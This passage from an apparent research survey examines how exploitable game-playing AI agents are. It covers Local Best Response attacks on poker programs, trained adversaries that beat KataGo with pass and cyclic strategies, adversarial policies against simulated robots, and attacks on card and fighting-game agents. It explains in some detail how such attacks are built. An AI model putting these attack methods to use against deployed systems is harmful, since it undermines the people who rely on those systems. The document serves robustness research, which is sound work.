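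### Local Best Response

No-limit hold'em is far too large for anyone to calculate exactly how much a program can lose. Lisý and Bowling therefore designed a simple attacker, Local Best Response (LBR), which has access to the program's strategy and plays ordinary hands against it.

LBR keeps a probability for each private hand the program could hold. All hands start out equally likely. After each of the program's actions, LBR multiplies every hand's probability by how often the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the program raises four times as often with a pair of aces as with a seven and a two, a raise quadruples the probability of the aces relative to that of the other hand.

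LBR then compares its own options by looking one action ahead. It assumes that the program may fold in reply, but that otherwise nobody bets again. Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling and w the chance of winning when the cards are shown. For a raise of a chips, let f be the chance that the program folds, and w′ the chance of beating the hands that don't fold. Folding is worth 0, and the other values are:

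calling = w·P − (1 − w)·c

raising = f·P + (1 − f)·[w′·(P + a) − (1 − w′)·(c + a)]

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, calling costs 50, and LBR has a poor hand with a 30% chance of winning. Calling is worth 30 − 35 = −5 chips. If LBR raises by 100, the program folds 60% of its hands, and LBR has a 20% chance of beating the rest. Raising is then worth 60 + 0.4 × (40 − 120) = 28 chips. LBR bluffs here because the program folds too often.

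LBR makes only legal plays and never sees the program's cards, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error.

Lisý and Bowling first tried it on a player who always calls. The best response to such a player is to wait until all the public cards are out and go all-in with any hand that is more likely to win than lose. This happens in half of all hands, and those bets win three-quarters of the time and lose a quarter of the time. With 200 big blinds at stake, the average gain is

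½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand,

or 50,000 units. LBR won only about 34 big blinds when it could bet from the start, because it went all-in as soon as its chances passed 50%, and some of those hands got worse as more cards came. When the researchers made it call through the first two rounds, it won 49.

### What LBR won from the competition programs

The same patient strategy also worked against strong opponents. At the 2016 competition, the top three programs had finished within 24 units per hand of each other in each of their matches. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older versions of Hyperborean. The table gives LBR's winnings in units per hand.

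| Program | LBR may only fold or call | LBR's best setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

With 97.5% confidence, each program could lose more than 3,180 units per hand, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand. The attack took little computation, with a batch of 1,000 hands running in half an hour to eight hours. But LBR had full access to each program's probabilities, which an ordinary opponent wouldn't see.

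Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but LBR won about 700 units more from Slumbot than from Act1. Slumbot's winning margin was so small that *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) calls the two programs statistically indistinguishable in head-to-head play. Because LBR gives only lower bounds, a stronger attacker might have won more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

These programs were among the best in a competition between programs, but nobody had shown that they could beat the best human players, so calling them superhuman would be an overstatement. Claudico, another program of the period, lost to a team of professionals by 91 units per hand in 2015, and Moravčík and colleagues judged that abstraction-based programs were still behind expert humans. LBR's results show that programs with nearly equal match scores can have very large weaknesses, but Polaris is a better example of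 a program that beat professionals and was still exploitable.

Sources disagree about what caused the losses. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes them to translation, the step that maps an opponent's real bet to one of the few sizes in the abstraction. Lisý and Bowling attribute more of the losses to the grouping of cards, and their experiments support this for the Hyperborean programs. LBR won more than 4,700 units from both versions while using only bet sizes that were in the programs' own abstractions, so the programs did not have to translate any of its bets.

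Translation alone can also make a program much easier to exploit. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished every card but knew only one bet size besides all-in. LBR lost 536 units per hand when it kept to those bets and won 2,403 when it used other sizes. They also computed the exact best response within the program's own bets, which won 90 units per hand. The program was therefore exploitable even with the bets that made LBR lose heavily, so LBR's failure to beat a later program does not show that the program is unexploitable.

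### Solving the game during play

DeepStack, built by Moravčík and colleagues, does not store a strategy for the whole game. Each time it must act, it uses CFR to solve the next part of the hand from the actual cards and bets on the table, chooses one action and discards the solution. It looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each private hand is worth beyond that point. The researchers trained its main networks on about 11 million randomly generated poker situations.

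Solving part of a poker game can make a strategy worse. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, show this with a coin game. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both choose heads two-thirds of the time, and the first player wins 2/3 on average. If the first player solves the decision again, assuming the opponent still plays this way, heads (2/3 × 1) and tails (1/3 × 2) look equally good, so a solver could settle on always playing heads. The opponent can then switch to tails, and the first player wins nothing. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, also find that re-solving the end of a game can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games, though it guarantees low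 exploitability in others.

Safe re-solving avoids this by giving the imagined opponent one more option. With each possible hand, the opponent may either play on or stop and collect what that hand could already win against the earlier strategy. The new solution can't concede more than this to any hand, so it is no more exploitable in the full game than the strategy it replaces. DeepStack keeps a running list of these amounts as it plays. Moravčík and colleagues prove that its exploitability is less than

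k₁·ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is a limit on the network's error, T is the number of CFR rounds, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. To play at human speed, however, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and this removes the guarantee.

In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. After a correction for luck, it won 486 ± 40 units per hand. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

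Moravčík and colleagues then ran LBR against DeepStack in four settings. LBR lost in all of them, by 383 to 775 units per hand. It had won thousands of units from earlier programs, so these losses show that DeepStack had removed the weaknesses this attack could find. *Student of Games* (2021) concludes from LBR's results that limiting its own bets doesn't make an agent easy to exploit, as long as the agent sees the opponent's real bets.

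LBR's loss to DeepStack gives no useful lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability and doesn't show that it is low. Moravčík and colleagues say that their tests do not prove DeepStack flawless. LBR can miss large weaknesses, as it did against the program that distinguished every card. Timbers and colleagues found that even against a player who acts at random, LBR won only 65% of the available winnings. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) reports that after only 34 rounds of CFR in the simplified game of Leduc poker, LBR could no longer make a profit against the resulting strategy, although an exact best response still could.

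Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professional specialists in January 2017. It used an abstraction early in each hand and re-solved the game towards the end. *PokerSkill* (2026) describes both DeepStack and Libratus as superhuman. The match is strong evidence of Libratus's average-case performance, but it does not establish an upper limit on how much a best response could win from it.

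### Measurements since 2017

Stronger attackers have since exposed larger losses than LBR does. Milec and colleagues built one that can look several actions ahead and, like DeepStack, estimates what each hand is worth beyond that point. Against a newer version of Slumbot, it won 1,774 ± 137 units per hand, compared with 1,388 ± 150 for LBR and 1,259 for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Slumbot had improved a good deal, since LBR won 4,020 against the 2016 version, but it could still lose more than twice as much as a player who always folds.

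No such measurement exists for the strongest recent program, GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that computes its strategy during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 units per hand over 150,000 hands. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, describe its exploitability as "close to zero" but support its strength with match results. They point out that match results miss one kind of mistake, because a player who picks the right actions in the wrong proportions, for example by bluffing too often, loses nothing to an equilibrium opponent. Language models lost at least 160 units per hand to GTO Wizard AI, and Provost and colleagues think the models are probably also highly exploitable, because the models vary their play too little.

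Longer training by self-play can reduce exploitability without eliminating it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports on Solly, an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game with different rules. Attackers trained against an early version of Solly won about 1 point per round, out of a possible 2, but only about 0.25 against versions that had trained for much longer. These are again lower bounds on how much Solly can lose, and part of the decline may be only because the remaining weaknesses were harder for the attackers to learn.

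The newest figure for no-limit hold'em comes from *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, September 2026). The agent trained by self-play for four days on a single graphics processor. It uses no card abstraction and can bet any amount. Over 900,000 hands it finished level with Slumbot, at +13.5 ± 36.7 units per hand. Its LBR result was −1,623 ± 159. This is probably the agent's own score, meaning that it lost about 1.6 big blinds per hand, because if it were LBR's score, LBR would have lost more than twice as much as it would by folding every hand.

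After four days of training, the agent matched a program that had taken years to develop, and it appears to be about as exploitable. Kubíček and colleagues left out re-solving to test the training method alone. In their earlier experiments on small games, where they could compute exploitability exactly, re-solving greatly improved weak strategies but slightly worsened strong ones. They have not yet measured how much of the 1,623 units re-solving would recover.

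## Go: attackers trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained attackers against KataGo and found two strategies that beat it. The pass attack depends on how computers score a finished game, and the cyclic attack captures a large group of KataGo's stones.

### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of the same colour connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points directly beside a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes its stones from the board.

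A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. Experienced players can usually tell long before the end of the game which groups will survive. They call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board. Another rule forbids repeating an earlier position, which stops players from capturing and recapturing at the same point forever. Players call a fight over such a point a ko.

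A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection their stones surround. White also gets a bonus, 6.5 points in these experiments, because Black moves first.

Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs need a rule that requires no judgement, and the standard one, Tromp-Taylor scoring, counts the board as it stands. An empty area scores for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so a few uncaptured dead stones can cancel a large territory. Wang and colleagues used KataGo's version of this rule, which first removes enemy stones from any area its owner could keep even by passing for the rest of the game. Other dead stones stay on the board and count.

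### How the attacker learns

The attacker trains the same way KataGo did, except that it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself. It learns only from positions where it is the attacker's turn, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The attacker's search also predicts replies differently, by running KataGo's network on the position and drawing the reply from the network's move probabilities. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply, so it would reject a move that wins if KataGo ignores it but loses if KataGo answers it. If KataGo's network ignores such a move 90% of the time, the attacker rates the move as winning 90% of the time.

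This prediction is accurate only when KataGo plays without search, since search can change its choice. Wang and colleagues also built a version of the attacker that runs KataGo's full search for every predicted reply. This version predicts better, but the compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of visits KataGo uses. They therefore relied mainly on the version that predicts replies without search, even when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

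The attacker starts with random weights and a small network, which needs about 1/48 as much computation per position as KataGo's. Starting from KataGo's weights would have required access the attacker isn't supposed to have, and random weights also encourage it to explore unusual play. But a network with random weights loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so it has few wins to learn from.

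Wang and colleagues dealt with this by training the attacker on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so the attacker could begin against an old, weak one. The main attacker's curriculum had 28 stages. The first 11 went from an early network to the latest one, all without search, and the attacker moved on each time it won more than half its games. The remaining stages raised the latest network's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072, and the attacker had to win three-quarters of its games to move on.

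### The pass attack

The first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest KataGo network playing without search.

The attacker secures one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board and places some weak stones there. According to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win decisively. Instead, it passes too early. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game, and the attacker's remaining stones keep KataGo's large area from scoring.

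KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games and won the other three. After its final move, its network predicted, on average, a win by about 135 points, but KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86.

Some Go players objected that this wasn't a real win. Under human rules, the players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead, and KataGo would have won easily. In the forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one participant pointed out that KataGo had trained with this kind of computer scoring, and Wang and colleagues add that no other set of rules was more common in its training. They had also turned off KataGo's option to pass early for the convenience of human opponents, so the early passes were its own mistake.

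Even so, the pass attack is weak evidence about superhuman play, because it reveals little about whether KataGo can misjudge an ordinary fight, and a little search defeats it. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%. An attacker that simulated KataGo's full search won 88% of games at that setting, but only 8% when KataGo used 16 visits, which is still well short of superhuman strength. Without search, an older KataGo network lost every game even to a much cruder attack, an opponent that chose legal moves at random.

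Wang and colleagues then blocked the attack by adding a rule to KataGo's code that lets it pass only when it has no legal moves left outside permanently safe territory. The defended program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits. The pass attacker lost all 1,000 games against the defended program.

The rule also created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever plays first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. The defended program isn't allowed to pass there, so it destroys its own group. Wang and colleagues trained another attacker that learned to set up such positions, though this attacker lost to the original KataGo.

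### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues' main attacker, trained against the defended version of KataGo, found a strategy that doesn't depend on passing or on how the game is scored. The attacker leads KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring, then surrounds the group and captures it. KataGo's network rates these groups as much safer than they are.

In the project's *Game analysis*, co-author and expert-level player Kellin Pelrine goes through a typical game. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, enough for superhuman play.

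| Move | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 9 | The attacker has opened badly, and KataGo puts its own chance of winning at over 90%. |
| 20 | The attacker starts to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards, these stones are dead. Elsewhere it plays near the edges, and KataGo takes control of the centre. |
| 74 | The attacker begins to use the "dead" stones in an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left, which have joined up into a ring. |
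| 189 | The attacker closes the trap. Until this move, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. |
| 298 | The game ends, and the attacker wins by 83.5 points. |

Pelrine thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one of the moves that would have saved the ring.

KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, and often lowers it only one move before losing the ring. In another game, where KataGo used 4,096 visits, the estimate swung during a ko fight from 91% at move 248 to under 1% at move 250 and over 99% at move 254. It then fell sharply and recovered once more before the attacker captured the group at move 273.

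Games from different stages of the attacker's training show that it developed this strategy gradually. It first beat weak networks in a variety of ways, with no pattern that a human expert could identify. After about 220 million training steps, it was trapping large groups that were short of liberties, but these were usually not rings, and the method almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps, it mostly attacked rings. It began to beat deep search consistently only near 500 million steps, when its traps became inescapable more moves before the capture, making them harder for search to detect in time.

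The attacker gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it loses heavily if the trap fails. The project's *Cyclic attack* page has ten sample games against the defended program at 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. Wang and colleagues also looked at ten games that the attacker lost. In all ten, it had set up a ring or something very close to one. In four, the attacker could have captured the ring but made a mistake. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, often with moves it might have made anyway to finish off a won game, so a loss for the attacker doesn't mean that KataGo detected the threat.

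### Win rates by depth of search

The attacker used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no search) | Defended | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Defended | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 50 | 82% |
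| 10,000,000 | Original | 50 | 72% |

The attacker does at least as well against the original program as against the defended one, so the ban on passing can't explain its wins.

The result at ten million visits rests on 36 wins in 50 games, and its standard error is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval for the attacker's win rate runs from roughly 60% to 84%, about two standard errors either side of the observed rate, so the attacker very probably wins more than half the time. An evenly matched attacker would win 36 or more games out of 50 in only about one in 770 such matches.

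The sample is too small to establish that KataGo does better with ten million visits than with one million, because the difference of 10 percentage points is 1.2 times its standard error. Wang and colleagues also ran the longer search on 1,024 parallel threads rather than 10, and more threads tend to weaken play for a given number of visits. More search does help KataGo, since the fall in the attacker's win rate from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million is too large to be chance. But ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

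Wang and colleagues also tested larger searches on individual positions. They took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker while using 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

The final version of the attacker set traps that were harder to see. It won games against KataGo playing with a million visits. When KataGo was given a billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from those games, it chose a losing move in all five.

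Part of the reason is that KataGo had to detect the final attacker's traps more moves in advance. In 25 of the earlier attacker's wins, the attacker captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 of the final attacker's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations that KataGo's search might have to consider.

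A better attacker could probably win more often. The final attacker lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in five of those losses it reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When Wang and colleagues let it simulate KataGo's search in those five positions, it found the right move every time, though it needed anywhere from 10 to 100,000 visits of simulated search.

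Training this attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. A version trained with only 4.7% won about 65% of its games against the defended program at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 7.6% won 94%. The compute percentages depend on an estimate of KataGo's training compute. Its developers documented 6,730 GPU-days for an earlier stage, and Wang and colleagues scaled this up by the amount of training data to get at least 15,881 GPU-days.

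### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. With so few wins, the true rates could easily be half or twice as high. The results are still remarkable because the attacker plays like a novice, and even the best humans almost never beat either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

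Human players have provided better evidence that other programs share the weakness. Pelrine studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. He places a few stones for the program to surround, then surrounds the program's ring of stones and makes sure he can capture it before the program reacts. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

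On a public Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the highest-ranked bot available there. The bot ran a customised version of KataGo. With only 15 games, his true win rate could be as low as about 68%, but a top professional would expect to win almost no games against it. He also won after giving the bot a head start of three, five and nine stones. With nine extra stones, a human professional would win virtually every game against any opponent. At 100,000 visits, he beat both Leela Zero and a newly released KataGo network; the KataGo game is on the *Human games* page. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

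Pelrine's wins weaken the objection that unlimited queries gave the attacker an unfair advantage. He made no queries, and a nine-stone game starts from a very different position. The weakness is therefore a general pattern that people can learn to exploit, rather than one memorised sequence of moves. However, he learned to exploit it from an attacker that had made many queries. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had consistently exploited it before, although many players had used KataGo since 2019.

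Amateurs can beat the attackers, even though the attackers beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Tony Wang, an amateur, won his two recorded games against the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also won two games against the pass attacker, each by more than 250 points.

The attacker predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better prediction would have helped much, because the attacks often fail even against other versions of KataGo. As the pass attacker kept training against the latest network, its win rate against an older one fell to about 22%. The cyclic attacker beat most versions but did poorly against a very early, much weaker network. That network apparently did not recognize the trap either, but it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its group. A stronger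 network can therefore be easier to beat with a particular attack, but the early network was not more robust overall, since a different attack worked well against it.

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was superhuman by a wide margin, and self-play had already exposed it to opponents that were trying to win. Their success shows that a strongly superhuman program can have a weakness that takes only a fraction of its training compute to find and that people can exploit by hand. But all the programs that lost to the cyclic attack play the same game and have broadly similar designs. They may well share one flaw, so their losses are not independent cases. The experiments can't show how often such weaknesses occur in other kinds of systems, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

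### The earlier attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues had already attacked Go agents in a similar way. They trained their victims with the original AlphaZero method, and their attacker also took the victim's replies from its policy output. An attacker trained directly against victims using 800 search steps per move won 20% to 40% of its games. With a curriculum that raised the victim's search from 1 step to 800, they report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a 90% win rate against victims without search and 65% against victims using 800 steps.

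On either reading, the attack succeeded, but it is less clear that the victim was superhuman. The agent is proprietary and has no record of games against people. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with players of known strength, and their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human. The exploit was also narrower than the cyclic attack. In an earlier version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues describe an error in how AlphaZero judged passes at the end of the game, similar to the one behind the pass attack on KataGo. They did not block this error and then train a new attacker, so their experiment does not show whether AlphaZero had a weakness like KataGo's in ordinary fighting.

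They also made a comparison that the KataGo study lacks, training two AlphaZero agents that differed only in how the value output learned. The first learned from the final result of each game, and the second from the network's own estimates 25 moves later. The second agent was clearly stronger, winning about 77% of the games between the two. But the attacker won about 40% of its games against this agent and only 20% against the weaker one. A developer who chose the winner of their head-to-head games would have picked the agent more vulnerable to this attack.

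## Other games: whether trained attackers find the same gap

Go could be a special case. Researchers have also trained attackers against agents for simulated sports, fighting games and card games, but few of those agents had beaten a strong human player.

### Simulated sports

Several years before the KataGo study, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked simulated robots that compete in pairs. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In another, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other guards the goal. In two versions of sumo, humanoids or four-legged "ants" try to stay standing until the opponent falls.

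Another team had trained the victims by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. They could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of its network.

In the running game, the attacker won 86% of the time, while a normal blocker won 47%. The attacker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by feeding it a fixed, typical starting position instead of the blocker's actual position. The blinded runner beat the attacker in 99% of games, though it did much worse than before against the normal blocker. So the attacker wins because of how the runner reacts to seeing its body. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange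 behaviour alone isn't enough.

The attack worked less well in sumo, where lying down loses the game. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre instead. One of the three humanoid victims fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less than ordinary opponents did. It did poorly against the ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that ants are safer because the attacker's body accounts for fewer of the numbers the victim observes (15 rather than 24). But an ant also has four legs to stand on, so the comparison doesn't show which difference makes it safer.

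The researchers also trained the runner further against the attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new attacker, trained against the retrained runner, then won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner up.

Nobody has compared these victims with people, and some of them were clearly weak. In the penalty game, goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won up to 30% to 50% of games. The results may therefore show only that poorly trained agents are easy to beat.

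TiZero, an agent for simulated eleven-a-side football, is a stronger victim, though it too lacks a comparison with human players. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduces MADRID, a method that searches for starting positions in which TiZero plays badly. MADRID groups positions into 160 cells of the pitch by the ball's location. It repeatedly alters a stored position and estimates TiZero's regret, which is how much better another football agent would do from the same position. It keeps the new position if the regret is higher than before. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that the search exposed poor finishing and mishandling of the offside rule.

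Another agent does better from these positions, so TiZero's mistakes in them are real. But MADRID can place the ball and the players anywhere. An opponent in a match would have to reach the position through its own play, as KataGo's attacker does, and MADRID doesn't test whether an opponent could.

### Street Fighter

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of training agents for the video game *Street Fighter II*. In two, a pair of agents learn by fighting each other. The other three (fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training) keep a population of opponents. PSRO keeps adding best responses to that population, and league training includes agents trained only to exploit the others. For each method, the researchers froze the highest-rated agent on each side of the screen and trained a new agent against each one until the new agent stopped improving.

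| Training method | Rating of best agent (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning at two speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in computer opponent | 1395 / 1541 | not tested |

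On the left side, league training produced an agent rated 600 points above the one from independent learning, but with almost no measurable improvement in worst-case performance. The exploiter's win rate fell only from 96% to 94%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

However, these agents are not superhuman. The game's built-in opponent has a higher rating than every learned agent except the league's left-side player. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment. An exploiter could win 90% of its games against them just by being a better fighter, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents have a specific weakness or a general lack of skill.

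### Legends of Code and Magic

The agent ByteRL won a 2022 competition in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game for AI research that generates new cards for every match. It also beat a top-ten player from China at Hearthstone, a commercial card game. In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) trained an attacker that won about 90% of its games against ByteRL in Legends of Code and Magic, so the attacker's result and ByteRL's win over a top human come from different games.

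ByteRL chooses its moves directly from its network's output, without search. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) tested whether adding search would make such an agent harder to exploit. Rubin's agent imitates the competition's runner-up but also plans ahead. It guesses the opponent's hidden cards many times, simulates its own turn and one reply for each guess, and chooses the plan with the best average outcome. This method has no theoretical guarantee because it evaluates each guess as if both players could see all the cards. It could in principle have made the agent both stronger and more exploitable.

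Rubin's agent won 51.35% of 10,000 official games against ByteRL, while the same network without search won 26.8%. Rubin then repeated the published attack on ByteRL and also ran it against two versions of the new agent. Each attacker trained against a frozen defender on the same 32 decks.

| Defender | Attacker's final win rate |
| --- | --- |
| ByteRL | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 guesses | 61.9% |
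| Search with 64 guesses | 69.3% |

Both players use the same deck, so an equally good player would win about half the time. The attack's win rate was 40 percentage points above that level against ByteRL, but only 12 points above it against the version with 16 guesses. Rubin describes this as a 28-point difference between closely matched agents.

The search agent's even result against ByteRL, 50.5%, came from a version that made 64 guesses and did not know the opponent's deck. The attacked versions did know the deck, and with that knowledge the search agent beat ByteRL 59.6% of the time, so the attacked agents were less evenly matched than the 50.5% suggests. Rubin also ran the attack only once per defender, so chance could explain why the version with more guesses did worse. Still, the gaps of 21 and 28 points are large, and they suggest that search can make an agent considerably harder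 to exploit as well as stronger. It is unknown whether a better attacker would close those gaps.

### Attackers that can change the rules

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) lets the attacker delete some of the victim's legal moves before the victim chooses, a power that no player has. In the largest experiment, a 40-card version of Leduc poker, the victim lost 0.09 points per hand with all its moves available, 0.63 when moves disappeared at random, and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which to remove. Training the victims for longer under these conditions did not help them recover. The victims were small agents that nobody had compared with people.

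Rock-paper-scissors shows why we can learn little about the victim's skill from this result. A player who chooses each move with equal probability can't be exploited. If an attacker removes rock from that player's options, the best remaining strategy is to play paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds of the time. Even playing this way without mistakes, the player loses a third of a point per round on average to a good opponent. Removing rock has lowered the value of the game from 0 to −1/3, and training can't restore it. Kujur's experiments are useful for systems that may lose abilities, for example through a hardware failure, but they don't measure exploitability in the original game.

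In cooperative games, an attacker can do too much damage even with legal moves, by refusing to help. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, therefore allow only attackers whose behaviour is a best response to at least one possible partner. The restriction is unnecessary in two-player zero-sum games, where hurting the opponent is the same as playing to win.

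### The newest superhuman agents

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the top three on an online platform in 2022. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes former world champion Vincent de Boer, who expected DeepNash "to also do very well" at the World Championship. At a demonstration there in 2023, it won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

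Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that DeepNash's online opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. When Sokota and colleagues tested their own program, Ataraxos, they told the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer that it would not adapt to him. They gave him 20 games over three weeks to find a weakness and paid him extra for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

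Niemeijer had even more practice at Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego. He played 50 games against a version of the program without search and lost 26 to 21, with 3 draws. He then played 50 more against a version with search, which used the same distribution of starting arrangements, and lost 31 to 14, with 5 draws.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports an even longer test. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. A frozen agent played 1,147 rated games on the public server over two months, won 82.5% and finished first in every weekly ranking. Its record against the two strongest humans is 189–67 and 32–18. The agent won 12 of the last 15 games against these players, whose results should have improved if they had been learning to exploit it.

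This is good evidence that top players can't easily find a winning trick by hand, but it doesn't rule out one that a trained attacker could find. With KataGo, people learned the cyclic attack only after a program had found it. No trained attack on Ataraxos or the Generals.io agent seems to have been published.

Sokota and colleagues report that, during development, reducing the randomness in their program's play too quickly often made it easy to exploit. Straka and colleagues deploy a running average of their network's weights, partly in the hope that it would still be able to handle older opponents. The average beats the latest network by a small margin, but that result measures ordinary strength rather than resistance to exploitation.

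### Comparing victims and attackers

| Victim | Strength relative to humans | Attacker | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated humanoids | Never compared | Trained, legal moves only | Usually succeeded |
| Simulated ants | Never compared | Trained, legal moves only | Largely failed |
| TiZero | Never compared | Search over starting positions | Found tactical errors |
| *Street Fighter* agents | Lose to simple human tactics | Trained, legal moves only | Won 88–100% |
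| ByteRL | Beat a top player in another game | Trained, legal moves only | Won about 90% |
| Rubin's search agents | Never compared | Trained, legal moves only | Won 62–69% |
| Small poker agents | Never compared | Could delete the victim's moves | Caused heavy losses |
| Ataraxos | Superhuman | Human champion, 20 games | Failed |
| Generals.io agent | Superhuman | Top humans, hundreds of games | Failed |

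None of the trained attackers in the table faced a victim that had been shown to be superhuman in the same game. Go is still the only game with a successful trained attack on a clearly superhuman agent. In poker, Local Best Response failed to exploit DeepStack, but that attacker can miss large weaknesses. The results from the other games therefore show that self-play often leaves exploitable weaknesses in agents of modest or unknown strength, but it is unclear how often this happens in superhuman agents.

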